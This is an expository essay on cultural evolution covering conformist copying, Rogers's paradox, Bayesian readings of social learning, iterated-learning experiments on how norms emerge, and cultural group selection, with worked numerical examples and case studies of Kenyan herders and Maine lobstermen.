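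This is good evidence that people copy, but weaker evidence about whom they copy. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so the first column of the table gives an S-curve even without conformity. People who decide without copying anyone could also produce an S-curve, for instance if a tool gets steadily cheaper and most buyers have roughly the same amount to spend.

Jansson shows how much conformity can change the outcome. In his simulation, guests choose among five restaurants. When they choose in proportion to the number of people already eating at each one, crowds are uneven, but the most popular restaurant changes over the evening. When he raises those numbers to a power greater than one, which is another way to model conformity, a single restaurant comes to dominate, although none has better food than the others. He also describes an experiment in which people chose new music with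 or without seeing others' choices. Seeing those choices made the songs' success more unequal and the success of any particular song harder to predict.

### Why cheap copying may leave nobody better off

Copying saves people the trouble of finding things out, but Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that it need not make a population better off. He invented a species, the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each with one behaviour that suits it. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, but doing so takes time and is dangerous. A copier does whatever a random member of the previous generation did. In each generation the environment resets with probability u, after which either state is equally likely.

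Let w be baseline fitness, b the gain from behaving rightly (and the loss from behaving wrongly), c the fraction of b that individual learning costs, and q the share of copiers. If copying itself is free, the two fitnesses are

learner: w + b(1 − c)

copier: w + b(1 − q)(1 − u) / [1 − q(1 − u)]

In the copier's formula, each behaviour originates with an individual learner, and the copier benefits from it only if no reset has occurred since that learner worked it out.

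If w = 1, b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, an individual learner has a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because nearly everyone available to copy has just checked the environment. Copying therefore spreads, and as it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. It stops spreading when eight in nine snerdwumps are copiers, because a copier's fitness has then fallen to 1.5. The population's average fitness is then the same as it was before anyone copied.

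The average is higher along the way, at about 1.67 when 60% of snerdwumps copy. But copiers then have 1.78 and learners 1.5, so natural selection keeps favouring copiers, and each additional copier makes the shared information slightly more out of date for the rest. Fresh information is a public good in this model, and individual learners bear the whole burden of producing it.

Rogers also calculated how closely such a population could follow its environment. For a population in which nine in ten are copiers to reach a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment, the environment would have to change as rarely as once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

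He was challenging the assumption that a capacity for culture must raise average fitness if natural selection produced it, not claiming that human culture is useless. He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do. For example, someone who copies which side of the road others drive on is right because the others drive there, and that information doesn't become outdated however many people copy it. The result matters more for norms whose benefits depend on the physical world, such as rules about water or food preparation.

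Rogers noted that his copiers do not seek out the successful, favour useful behaviours, improve what they copy, or decide when to copy. Most replies add one of these four features. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, propose a strategy of copying first, then learning individually if the result is unsatisfactory. They find that it always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. In the example above, a population of such learners would average 1.975 if checking carried no penalty, because the environment switches in only one generation in twenty and learners bear the penalty for individual learning only then.

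The obvious weakness in the reply to Rogers is that it relies on learners being able to check whether a practice works. Manioc, a starchy root, can release hydrogen cyanide unless people process it properly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts from Henrich's work, the bitter taste disappears before the root is safe, and symptoms appear well after the meal. A critical learner who shortened the procedure and tasted the result would conclude that the shorter version worked. The effects of many norms are at least this slow and hard to trace, so the reply works best for practices that fail quickly and visibly.

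Other additions do not resolve the paradox. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds several age classes to Rogers's population and finds that pure copying still does not raise average fitness. It also states that successful replies all require culture to make individual learning either more accurate or less demanding.

Copying can also fail when nothing in the environment changes. Henrich has suggested that Tasmanians lost complex technologies because their population was too small to invent improvements as fast as learners made mistakes, though critics dispute both his assumptions and the fit with the data. His learners copy something useful badly, which is a different problem from that of Rogers's copiers, who perfectly copy something out of date. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, separated the two problems in series of language models, each trained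 partly on text from the one before. When 2,000 invented facts changed at a set rate, faster change made the models less accurate and more likely to give answers that had once been correct.

### What people do when the environment changes

In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) put 4,800 people into simulations modelled on Rogers's. Participants judged whether 80 dots were mostly blue or mostly yellow. Some saw the dots for one second, long enough to be right more than 95% of the time. Others saw what earlier participants had chosen instead, and in some conditions could pay a little to see the dots too. The right answer switched every ten generations. The ability to copy began as a rare mutation, which spread if the simulated individuals who had it did well.

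People showed some of the skills that the replies to Rogers require. They sometimes checked the dots when the social information looked doubtful, and they noticed when an answer was gaining ground. Some participants persistently went against the majority, which kept the unpopular answer in use until it became correct. These habits did not prevent large losses after each switch, and the many strongly conformist participants made the losses worse.

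The experiment shows that people can be both critical and conformist when they copy others, but it provides little evidence of how they balance the two outside the laboratory. Participants looked at dots for a dollar or two, without the risk of offending village elders by disagreeing or damaging their reputation by being wrong.

### Popularity as a summary of evidence

In *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) studied a year of activity by 57,455 users of eToro, a financial website where people trade with real money and can choose to copy another user's trades automatically. The site shows how many followers each trader has and how well each has performed.

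The researchers propose that users choose in two steps, which they call social sampling. A user first picks a trader to consider, with a probability proportional to that trader's popularity. The user then accepts the trader with probability η if recent performance was good and 1 − η if it was bad, and starts again after a rejection. The probability of ending up with trader j is therefore proportional to

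popularity of j × (η after a good day, or 1 − η after a bad day)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with popularity as the prior and recent performance as the evidence. Each user looks at only one recent result for each trader they consider. But popularity reflects the earlier results that other users looked at, so the group can accumulate information from many more results than any one user has seen.

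The match is exact only if the crowd is infinitely large, one trader has a good day with probability η, and every other trader is no better than a coin toss. A trader's share of followers then equals the probability, given all results so far, that this trader is the best. Choosing options with these probabilities is called Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method for trying uncertain options while also profiting from the good ones. If the evidence makes one option 70% likely to be the best, a decision-maker using this method chooses it 70% of the time and keeps learning about the others by choosing them the remaining 30%.

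Behaviour on eToro fits the two-step rule fairly well. Traders who were already popular gained more new followers than others did when they performed well, and lost more when they performed badly. A statistical model that included the product of popularity and performance explained 37% of the variation in new followers. Without the product it explained 27%, and a model based only on performance over 30 days explained less than 1%.

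The evidence that the crowd learned is weaker. The correlation between popularity and the ideal Bayesian probability was only 0.03 across all traders, and 0.17 among traders with at least one follower. The best-fitting η was 0.51. At that value, if a trader with 80% of the followers has a bad day and the only rival has a good one, the trader's share drops to 79.4%. In Krafft and colleagues' simulations, a larger η would have earned more on these data, so the crowd learned more slowly than it could have. They acknowledge that the website let users sort traders by popularity, which may have encouraged the behaviour they found. Past success in currency trading may also be a poor guide to skill.

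In an earlier preprint from the same project, *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) examined what happens if people give popularity too much or too little weight. They raised popularity to a power γ, so that γ = 1 means weighting each option in proportion to its popularity. That value fitted the users' choices best and, in simulations, gave far better group results than values only slightly higher or lower. This test bears directly on conformity, but the main text of the 2021 article does not include it.

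A case with two options shows why the outcome is so sensitive to γ. Each round raises the current odds to the power γ and then multiplies them by the new evidence, so evidence from k rounds ago has weight γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, a result from ten rounds ago counts for about a third as much as a new one, so the crowd gradually forgets old evidence and never settles firmly on the best option. With γ = 1.1, the old result counts 2.6 times as much as a new one, so an option that was lucky early on keeps a lead that later evidence cannot overturn.

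Conformity in the strict sense means a γ above 1, so the best-fitting value implies that eToro users as a group were not conformists, although many of Morgan and colleagues' participants were. This may be because a trader's followers could see daily results, while most of Morgan's copiers could see only other people's answers. In the simulations the best option never changed; if it did, some forgetting would be an advantage.

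A village could learn about its norms in the same way only if people could see how well each norm had recently performed and that performance did not depend on how many people followed it. A rule about inheritance meets neither condition, but a trader's returns on eToro come close to meeting both, because the users' trades are too small to move the currency market.

### Chains of learners with no feedback

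Norms also change when nobody receives any signal about which is better. In iterated learning, each person learns from the behaviour of someone who learned it in the same way. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied learners who all share the same prior, update it correctly by Bayes' rule, and then adopt a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. They proved that over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first person in the chain believed.

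A sharing rule might have two versions. Under A, people share with all neighbours, and under B, they share only with kin. Every child is born expecting A with probability 0.7. Each child watches one adult act once, and the act fits the adult's own rule 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a child who sees an act that fits A adopts A with probability 0.90, and a child who sees an act that fits B still adopts A with probability 0.37.

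If the first adult follows B, the chance of following A is 47.5% for the next person and 62.8%, 67.7% and 69.3% for the three after that, and it levels off at 70%. If the first adult followed A, the chance would fall to the same level. Showing each child more acts would slow the change but would not alter the final level.

To prove this, suppose the adults' rules already occur in the proportions of the prior. The acts that children see then occur exactly as often as the prior predicts, and averaging the correct posteriors over such data gives the prior again. The proportions therefore don't change. Because every hypothesis here can lead to every other, all chains converge to these proportions.

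Each learner in the chain is a perfect Bayesian, but the chain gains no information about which rule works better, because all its data come from other learners. The only lasting influence is the expectation every child starts with. Outside evidence would add a second influence. If half of the children observed the world instead of another learner, and what they saw favoured B four times out of five, the share following A would settle at about 57%.

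The result also depends on learners choosing rules at random, in proportion to each rule's probability. If they always chose the more probable rule instead, a prior of 0.7 for A would lead each child to adopt whichever rule fitted the act it observed, and the chain would settle at half A and half B. With a prior of 0.85, every child would choose A whatever it saw, and B would vanish in one generation. A moderate shared expectation can therefore produce a universal custom, so it is risky to infer a strong innate preference from a custom's universality.

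### From bad idea to forbidden act

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, used chains of this kind to study how advice becomes a rule. They suggest that two weak tendencies are enough. Teachers like to be brief, so they shorten "don't eat the berries because they are poisonous" to "don't eat the berries", and the next learner cannot pass on the reason. Learners who hear only the command tend to infer that the act is forbidden.

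In their first study, participants read about an island inhabited by blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks. Five versions of the text each described an act that was unsafe for Glerks, such as eating poisonous purple berries or entering caves where tigers live. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what they would tell a child. Each person in the next generation received one of these messages, chosen at random, and wrote a new one. Everyone also rated statements from 1 to 6, including that the act was forbidden and that Glerks were punished for it.

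The study produced 368 complete chains of four generations. The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 among people who had only read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and the rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Bare commands also became more common and reasons rarer. The change is clear but moderate. The "forbidden" rating started almost at the midpoint of 3.5, so many participants half assumed a prohibition before any transmission.

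Four further studies tested how far the effect extends:

- When the original text said only that Glerks found the berries "icky", the act still came to seem forbidden. People who received a bare command rated it 1.25 points more forbidden than people who received a command with a reason.
- When the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles, Glerk parents increasingly told their own children not to eat them. By the fourth generation, 44% of messages were bare commands to Glerks, who had never been at risk.
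- When the chain began with "Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries", the prohibition largely survived. Some participants also supplied a reason that nobody had given them, and taught that the berries were unsafe.
- When participants were teaching a newcomer instead of a child, ratings of prohibition and punishment again rose, though ratings of whether the act was permitted did not fall significantly.

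The Hibble study is the most informative about what a population learns. No Glerk gained anything by avoiding the berries, but the rule still spread because the message became simpler at each step. A payoff-based explanation of the finished norm would wrongly assume that it had benefited those who followed it.

The chains may also have been converging, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts. Ratings of "forbidden" rose by 0.24 points a generation in the chains that began with a danger and fell by 0.21 in those that began with a rule. Four generations are too few to tell whether the two sets of ratings would have met, and real participants may not share one prior, as the theorem assumes.

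All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, judging the customs of imaginary creatures. They could not test the berries, argue with their teacher or punish anyone. Partington and colleagues mention the first two limits, and suggest that disagreement among peers might stop a norm from forming. They also speculate that cooperation could become a duty in this way. Parents might first warn that cheats get a bad reputation, and later generations might hear only that cheating is wrong. The experiments did not test this idea, but it would fit the meat-sharing villages, where people who refuse to share become known as greedy.

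### Attraction as a rival to selection

In Partington and colleagues' chains, every usable message had the same chance of reaching the next generation. The prohibition therefore spread because people changed the messages they received, mostly in the same direction, and not because they preferred to copy it.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people usually take a hint from someone else and reconstruct an idea with the help of what they already know, feel or need, and seldom copy it literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a guest who tastes a Victoria sponge and goes home to bake one. The taste reminded the guest of a recipe they already knew, so they didn't have to work it out from the taste. Sperber calls the forms to which such reconstructions keep returning cultural attractors.

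An idea can be an attractor even if people don't find it attractive. If an engineering problem has only a few good solutions and they are easy to find, builders will keep arriving at them whether or not they copy one another. Other attractors depend on emotions common to nearly everyone, or on habits of thought found only in a small community.

The disagreement can be stated using the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. In the meat-sharing example, selection raised the average share given away from 28% to 30.9% in one generation. Suppose instead that neither norm gains followers, but every child finds "half" the easiest share to remember and ends up midway between 50% and the figure it was taught. The average then rises to 39% without any selection, nearly four times as large an increase. In these terms, Sperber's claim is that transmission is often more important than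 selection, and that theorists who treat the transmission term as copying error misidentify the main cause of change.

In a related objection to Boyd and Richerson's school, Scott-Phillips (2022) argues in *Biological adaptations for culture* that people's tendency to imitate the majority or the prestigious does not show that natural selection shaped them to do so. He gives more weight to flexible human communication, which can spread information without a special faculty for imitation. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raises a different doubt, that people may learn their learning habits from others.

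Models of biased copying are still useful despite these objections. Strong attraction can even help selection by producing a few stable variants for it to act on. If every child in a village turns a vague lesson into either "share equally" or "the hunter keeps the best part", a small preference for copying successful families can decide between the two rules. Attraction explains why those two rules exist and why nobody follows the many possible rules in between.

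Anyone can call a stable custom an attractor after the fact, so the theory of attraction helps explain a custom only if the theorist can say beforehand what pulls people towards it. Partington and colleagues did this by specifying brevity and the inference from commands before they ran the chains. Few historical norms allow such a test, but researchers can compare societies that had no contact. If people settle on equal shares of water only where rainfall is unpredictable, the rule probably reflects something they have learned about water. If they settle on equal shares in every climate, and divide meat and land the same way, it is more likely that they do so because equal shares are easy to remember and to defend in an argument.

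## Competition between groups

A village can settle on a poor rule about water because the rule is easy to remember, and its members may go on copying one another without discovering that it is a poor one. But neighbours with a better rule may grow numerous enough to take the village's land, its young people may move to join them, or its elders may decide to copy them. Cultural group selection is the spread of a cultural variant because the groups that hold it outlast other groups, outgrow them or attract more imitators.

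Defeat is the most obvious route, but a defeated group does not have to die out. Its members may scatter and take up the customs of whoever accepts them, which removes the losing group's customs just as surely. Imitation can be quicker, since a group can change a rule within a few years of seeing a neighbour prosper. However, outsiders often see the prosperity but not the rules behind it. Migration works when people leave badly run groups for better-run ones and adopt their customs. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* sorts the routes slightly differently, into faster growth, copying and direct conflict, and points out that only direct conflict predicts that people will behave differently when a rival group is present. So an experiment in which students cooperate more when they face another team does not test growth or copying.

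All of these routes work only if groups stay different long enough to compete. Newcomers bring other customs, and if customs mixed freely, neighbouring groups would soon be alike.

### Why punishment can preserve almost any norm

In a hypothetical village of 20 people, obeying a rule takes each person 3 units of effort a year. A rule-breaker loses 1 unit for each neighbour who punishes them, and each punishment takes the neighbour 0.2 units of effort. If all 19 neighbours punish, a rule-breaker saves 3 units and loses 19. Someone who obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others saves 0.2 units, and also loses 19 if the villagers punish that too. Nobody gains by breaking the rule or refusing to punish when everyone else does their part, and while everyone obeys, nobody has to put any effort into punishment.

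The same village would also be stable without the rule. The first person to adopt it would spend 3 units obeying it and 3.8 punishing the other 19. Those 19 would still disobey, because each would lose only 1 unit from the punishment but 3 from obeying. Obeying would become worthwhile only if at least four people punished together.

None of these numbers depends on what the rule requires, which could be sharing meat, clearing a ditch or burning part of every harvest. Boyd and Richerson published this result in 1992, in a paper on how punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Real enforcement can be about as harsh as in the example. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, men beat and fine members of their own age group who show cowardice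 in cattle raids.

The argument is weakest where it relies on people punishing those who fail to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers provide a public good, so people who cooperate but never punish can exploit them. Their solution is a slight tendency to copy the majority. When almost nobody breaks the rule, punishers rarely have to act and so are at little disadvantage, and even weak conformity can keep them common. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) offers a rival account in which punishment supports cooperation without selection between groups. Even if that account is right, punishment can preserve useless and harmful norms as well as useful ones, so it cannot by itself explain why enforced norms are so often useful.

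Cultural group selection theory holds that groups settle on different norms partly by accident, each norm is stable in its own group, and groups with more helpful norms then displace or convert the rest. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls this equilibrium selection and quotes Boyd, who describes the theory as being about "selection among groups with different social arrangements that are evolutionarily stable". On this reading, people who follow their group's norm do better than those who break it, so nobody has to sacrifice anything.

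### Falling in each group, rising overall

A norm that nobody enforces can also spread through competition between groups, at least for a while. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 80% of people cooperate in Group 1 but only 20% in Group 2. Each person's fitness is 1 plus 0.5 times the share of cooperators in their group, minus 0.1 if they cooperate.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
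| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.30 | 1.00 | |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 1.40 | 1.10 | |
| Average fitness | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Cooperators after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share falls in both. But Group 1, where most of them live, grows from 50% to 55% of the population, and the overall share of cooperators rises.

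The Price equation separates these effects. The units are now groups instead of people, and the change inside each group takes the place that imperfect teaching had when the units were people. If p_g is the share of cooperators in group g, W_g is the group's average fitness and w̄ is the overall average, then

Δp̄ = Cov(W_g, p_g)/w̄ + E(W_g Δp_g)/w̄

The covariance is 0.036, and dividing it by 1.2 gives a gain of 3.0 percentage points from selection between the groups. The other average is −0.016, and the same division gives a loss of 1.3 points from selection within them. The net change is the 1.7 points in the table.

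If the groups stay apart, the gain is temporary because cooperation keeps falling inside each group. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 59% in the eighth generation. By then 84% of people live in Group 1, so its further growth can add little, and cooperation declines towards zero. A fine of 0.1 on non-cooperators would prevent this by making them as fit as cooperators in the same group, if we ignore the effort of collecting the fine. With the fine, cooperation rises to 53.9% in one generation and continues towards 80% as Group 1 takes over.

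In this example, the non-cooperators in Group 1 have the highest fitness in either group, 1.40, so a visitor who copied the most successful person would copy a non-cooperator. Smith describes economic games in which players copied the top earners, who were the most selfish, and cooperation fell. Imitating a successful group spreads cooperation only if outsiders copy the group's typical behavior.

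### Inference with two levels

The match between selection and Bayes' rule extends to populations divided into groups. Suppose two bags hold red and blue coins, with 80% red in bag 1 and 20% red in bag 2. Someone picks a bag at random, draws a coin, tosses it and tells you only that it landed heads. In bag 1, the chance of heads is 65% for a red coin and 70% for a blue one. In bag 2, it is 50% for a red coin and 55% for a blue one. These chances are the fitnesses in the table divided by two.

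Within either bag, heads makes red less likely. But heads also raises the probability of bag 1 from 50% to 55%, and most coins in bag 1 are red. The probability of red therefore rises from 50% to 51.7%, exactly as cooperation did.

Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical because one unknown (the colour) depends on another (the bag). Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, proved that the match is general. A hypothesis corresponds to a type of individual in a particular group, which may itself belong to a larger group, and so on. As before, shares are priors and fitnesses are likelihoods. A group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, just as the chance of heads for bag 1 is the average over its coins (66%). Once the fine on non-cooperators makes a person's fitness depend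 only on their group, the evidence no longer bears directly on the individual's norm, and Czégel and colleagues call the individuals "frozen".

A society made of groups can therefore store what it has learned both in how common each norm is within a group and in how large each group has become. Group size is a crude record. If everyone in Group 1 buries the dead facing east and everyone in Group 2 buries them facing west, the eastward custom also rises from 50% to 55%, though it did nothing to help. That inference would be sound in the coin problem, where you know what each bag contains and the evidence concerns one coin from one bag, but in a society a successful group may have a particular custom only by chance.

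Frequency dependence weakens the Bayesian reading here too, because a cooperator's fitness falls as cooperators become rarer in the group. Czégel and colleagues acknowledge that selection within a fixed structure can adapt only so far, because the levels and types must be specified in advance. They interpret the appearance of a new level, as when single cells combined into multicellular organisms, as a change in the model's structure. A Bayesian compares structures by how well each fits the data on average over all its possible settings, which penalises needless complexity. The evolutionary counterpart of this average fit is average fitness.

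In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that chiefdoms and states are not new levels of this kind, because selection at a new level of life acts on things that reproduce on their own, as organisms do. Societies persist, grow and absorb one another, but they rarely produce offspring that inherit their makeup and compete in turn. If he is right, the mathematics of inference among existing groups may still apply to societies, but the account of how evolution learns a new structure does not.

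### How different neighbouring groups are

Cooperation rose in the two-group example because the groups differed so much. The usual measure of this difference, F_ST, is the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix and 1 if everyone within a group has the same trait but the groups differ. In the example, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between groups is 0.09, so F_ST is 0.36. Rearranging the Price equation shows that cooperation rises if F_ST exceeds the loss to a cooperator divided by the benefit, which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

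Genes rarely come near that. The largest genetic F_ST in a recent analysis of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002, according to Handley and Mathew. At that level, a cooperative act would have to bring the group 500 times what the individual loses. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath calculated cultural F_ST between neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes, and compared it with published genetic figures. The cultural differences were about ten times as large. Later work on the same survey found values between 0.10 and 0.20 between countries, which would lower the required benefit to between five and ten times the loss. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues describe this kind of variation as "massive in humans but modest or absent in other species" in *Cultural group selection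 follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*.

Countries are a favourable case, though, because they have their own schools, laws and news. Ethnic groups within a country differ much less. Only 1 to 2% of the variance in World Values Survey answers lies between them, so the benefit would again have to be 50 to 100 times the loss. F_ST also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. If customs shift gradually along a coast, dividing the coast in half will yield two different "groups" even if nobody there belongs to either. As *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) notes, migration, social learning and selection can all produce cultural distance, so a high F_ST does not show that groups have competed.

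Modellers have disagreed about whether differences this large can last when people move around. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and their colleagues analysed models in which cultural transmission made cooperation harder to evolve. *Why humans might help strangers* supports their view, concluding that conformity can undermine helping and that costly helping evolves more easily through genes than through culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, replied that culture adapts faster than genes, and that when several norms are stable, fast adaptation keeps groups different.

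Whether two groups keep different norms depends on how fast norms change within each group compared with how fast people move between them. Suppose norm A is common in one of two equal groups and rare in the other. Each season, A's share p in each group changes by Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), the formula for conformity in the previous section, which also describes a convention that works best where it is common. A fraction m of each group then changes places with people from the other. The groups can stay different only if m is less than one sixth of D. With D = 0.3 and 2% of people moving, A stays at about 93% in one group and 7% in the other. With D = 0.03 and the same 2% moving, both groups end up following the same norm.

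Boyd and colleagues make the stronger case about norms that people enforce, because enforcement provides the stable alternatives their argument requires. Lehmann and colleagues' result is a good reason for caution in other cases. When cooperators always do worse than their neighbours, as they did before the fine, copying successful neighbours faster only eliminates cooperators sooner.

### Evidence from Kenyan herders

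Handley and Mathew tested the prediction that, over time, people should come to feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups than strangers from groups unlike their own. For example, a population with a norm against stealing livestock from anyone who shares the norm should lose fewer animals to internal theft than one that forbids stealing only from relatives. It should therefore grow or attract converts.

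The study covered nine clans in four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water in dry northern Kenya, sometimes in large armed raids. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people about 49 norms of pastoral life. They also used 16 short stories in which one character could help or harm another, and recorded whether people endorsed the cooperative choice. F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. The predicted chance that a person would endorse cooperation nearly halved as F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

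Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own, but distance and F_ST were correlated at 0.93, which makes their effects very hard to separate. Handley and Mathew respond that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were less closely correlated with distance, at 0.63. This helps, although four ethnic groups make only six pairs. The study also did not follow any group as it grew or shrank, so it found the pattern that competition would leave without observing competition produce it.

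Unlike the other groups, the Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberated and agreed on this norm.

Smith points out a problem for any study of stated norms, which is that what people say can differ from what they do. Among the Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, parents say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters, and Tibetan pastoralists show the same mismatch. How a group fares in a drought or a raid depends on how its members act, which may differ from what they approve of in a story about sharing relief food.

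Smith's wider criticism is that "cultural group selection" covers several theories. In the oldest, people copy the majority so readily that they adopt norms against their own interest. Smith finds little experimental support for this, especially when it comes to cooperation. In a more recent version, punishment gives people a reason to follow whatever norm their group has. A third version doesn't specify a mechanism. It holds only that groups maintain burdensome institutions because they compete with other groups, so the institutions should become simpler when competition ends. The fine in the two-group example belongs to the version based on punishment. Without the fine, cooperation depended on one group's faster growth, much as in the third version.

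Smith does accept that groups with better technology and organisation have displaced others throughout history, as farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. But he doubts that people adopt their group's norms as indiscriminately as the models require. He argues that they assess norms and reshape them in their own interest where they can. Since a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, especially in wartime, self-interested people will often design norms that help the group. This point weakens the evidence for selection between groups the most, because a norm's usefulness does not prove that such selection produced it. Researchers also need to show that groups with the norm spread at the expense of groups without it.

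### Clans that die and lobster boats that advance

New Guinea offers some of the best data on how often groups fail. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises estimates that Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1995. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands, 18% of clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across New Guinean ethnic groups, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Typically, a clan lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

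Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that, at such rates, a trait that helps groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that only groups without the trait die out, at the median rate, and that daughter groups of the survivors replace them, with and without the trait in the same proportions as the survivors. The trait then takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of groups to 90%. If 20% of groups without the trait and 10% of groups with it die out each generation, the spread takes about 930 years. At the lowest New Guinean rate, it would take nearly 7,000 years even if only groups without the trait died out.

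Turchin objects that the groups that died out were clans rather than whole cultures. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, a sign that whole ethnolinguistic groups seldom displaced one another. The constant fighting was between clans that shared a language and, presumably, many norms. When a Mae Enga clan scattered, its members moved in with people much like themselves. Clan extinction can select only among norms that differ between clans, which Turchin thinks is why intense warfare did not lead to large states there. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is therefore probably too short for norms shared by all of a people's clans.

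Lobster fishing in Maine is a smaller case with a fuller history. A state licence gives a person the legal right to set traps, but in practice they must also be accepted by a harbour gang, a group of eight to about 50 boats that defends an unofficial stretch of sea. Members warn intruders and then cut their traps loose, which is illegal and invites revenge. Defence is a social dilemma because everyone in the gang benefits from territory that a few members take risks to defend. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, searched the industry's history for differences between groups and for ways practices could have spread.

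Waring and Acheson's clearest case of one group gaining at another's expense began around 1960, when fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay started setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where crews from New Harbor and Round Pond fished. Years of trap cutting followed, and the newcomers gradually turned the area into mixed fishing grounds. This history shows that an aggressive gang can win territory, but not whether its way of organising itself then spread. Waring and Acheson think it very likely that gangs learn from each other, but they found no direct evidence of it.

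From the 1950s, fishermen in most gangs competed by setting more and more traps. Proposals for a statewide limit failed repeatedly because regions wanted different numbers, and in the 1970s four islands set their own limits. A 1995 law divided the coast into seven zones with elected councils. The councils adopted trap limits and restrictions on new entrants, and these policies spread to most zones. The spread did not require any gang to lose its territory, but it did depend on the legislature first giving the zones the power to choose.

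### Fast enough for modern institutions?

Extinction is too slow to keep up with most problems that modern institutions face. At the median New Guinean rate, a better norm would spread from 10% of groups to about 14% in 50 years, even if every extinction removed a group with the worse norm. In Maine the problem changed faster than that. Engines extended the boats' range in the 1920s, competition in traps began in the 1950s, and the legal zones arrived in 1995. Rules that suited one period had little time to prevail through the failure of gangs that lacked them.

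A slow learner can still be accurate if it has enough data. Here the data are groups, and chance matters more when there are few of them. Suppose ten groups have a norm that lets 90% of groups survive a generation, and ten others have a worse norm that lets 80% survive. The groups with the worse norm will suffer fewer losses about 16% of the time, and the two sides will tie about 21% of the time, so selection fails to favour the better norm in about 37% of generations. With 100 groups on each side, those with the worse norm suffer fewer losses only about 2% of the time.

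The world's roughly 200 countries are far from statistically independent. They share legal traditions, borrow one another's constitutions and suffer the same recessions. If ten countries copy one neighbour's pension system and all prosper in the same boom, that is closer to one observation than to ten. Countries also seldom disappear now, so selection among them has to work mainly through imitation and migration. People may well move to a country for its wages without knowing which of its institutions produced those wages.

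Firms are much better suited to selection between groups, because there are many of them and they often fail. When competition between firms increased, cooperation within them increased too, a finding that Handley and Mathew regard as the most direct support so far for cultural group selection. Such competition could plausibly refine how a company shares out work or bonuses. It would help much less with constitutions, because each country has only one and may keep it for a century.

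Maine's lobster zones fall in between. Their coasts are similar and their fishers all catch lobster, and the zone councils can compare one another's rules and results without waiting for a harbour to fail. But there are only seven zones, and once most had adopted the same kind of limit on new entrants, the councils had few alternatives left to compare.

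## Why institutions are hard to improve by trial and selection

Maine's lobster boats had engines by the 1920s, but the elected councils that limit traps date only from 1995. Any fisherman could fit an engine, see how far he could travel, and keep it or sell it. He could not test a trap limit alone, because setting fewer traps than everyone else would only have reduced his catch. Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, argue that tools and institutions generally differ in this way. They expect people to try fewer alternatives for institutions than for tools, and institutions to improve more slowly.

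### A wheel that nobody had to understand

In an experiment in Lille, Maxime Derex and his colleagues showed how well selection can work on a tool. They asked students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two settings and speeds to the next person. Across 14 chains of five people, the average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. But the fifth person did no better than the first on a test of predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

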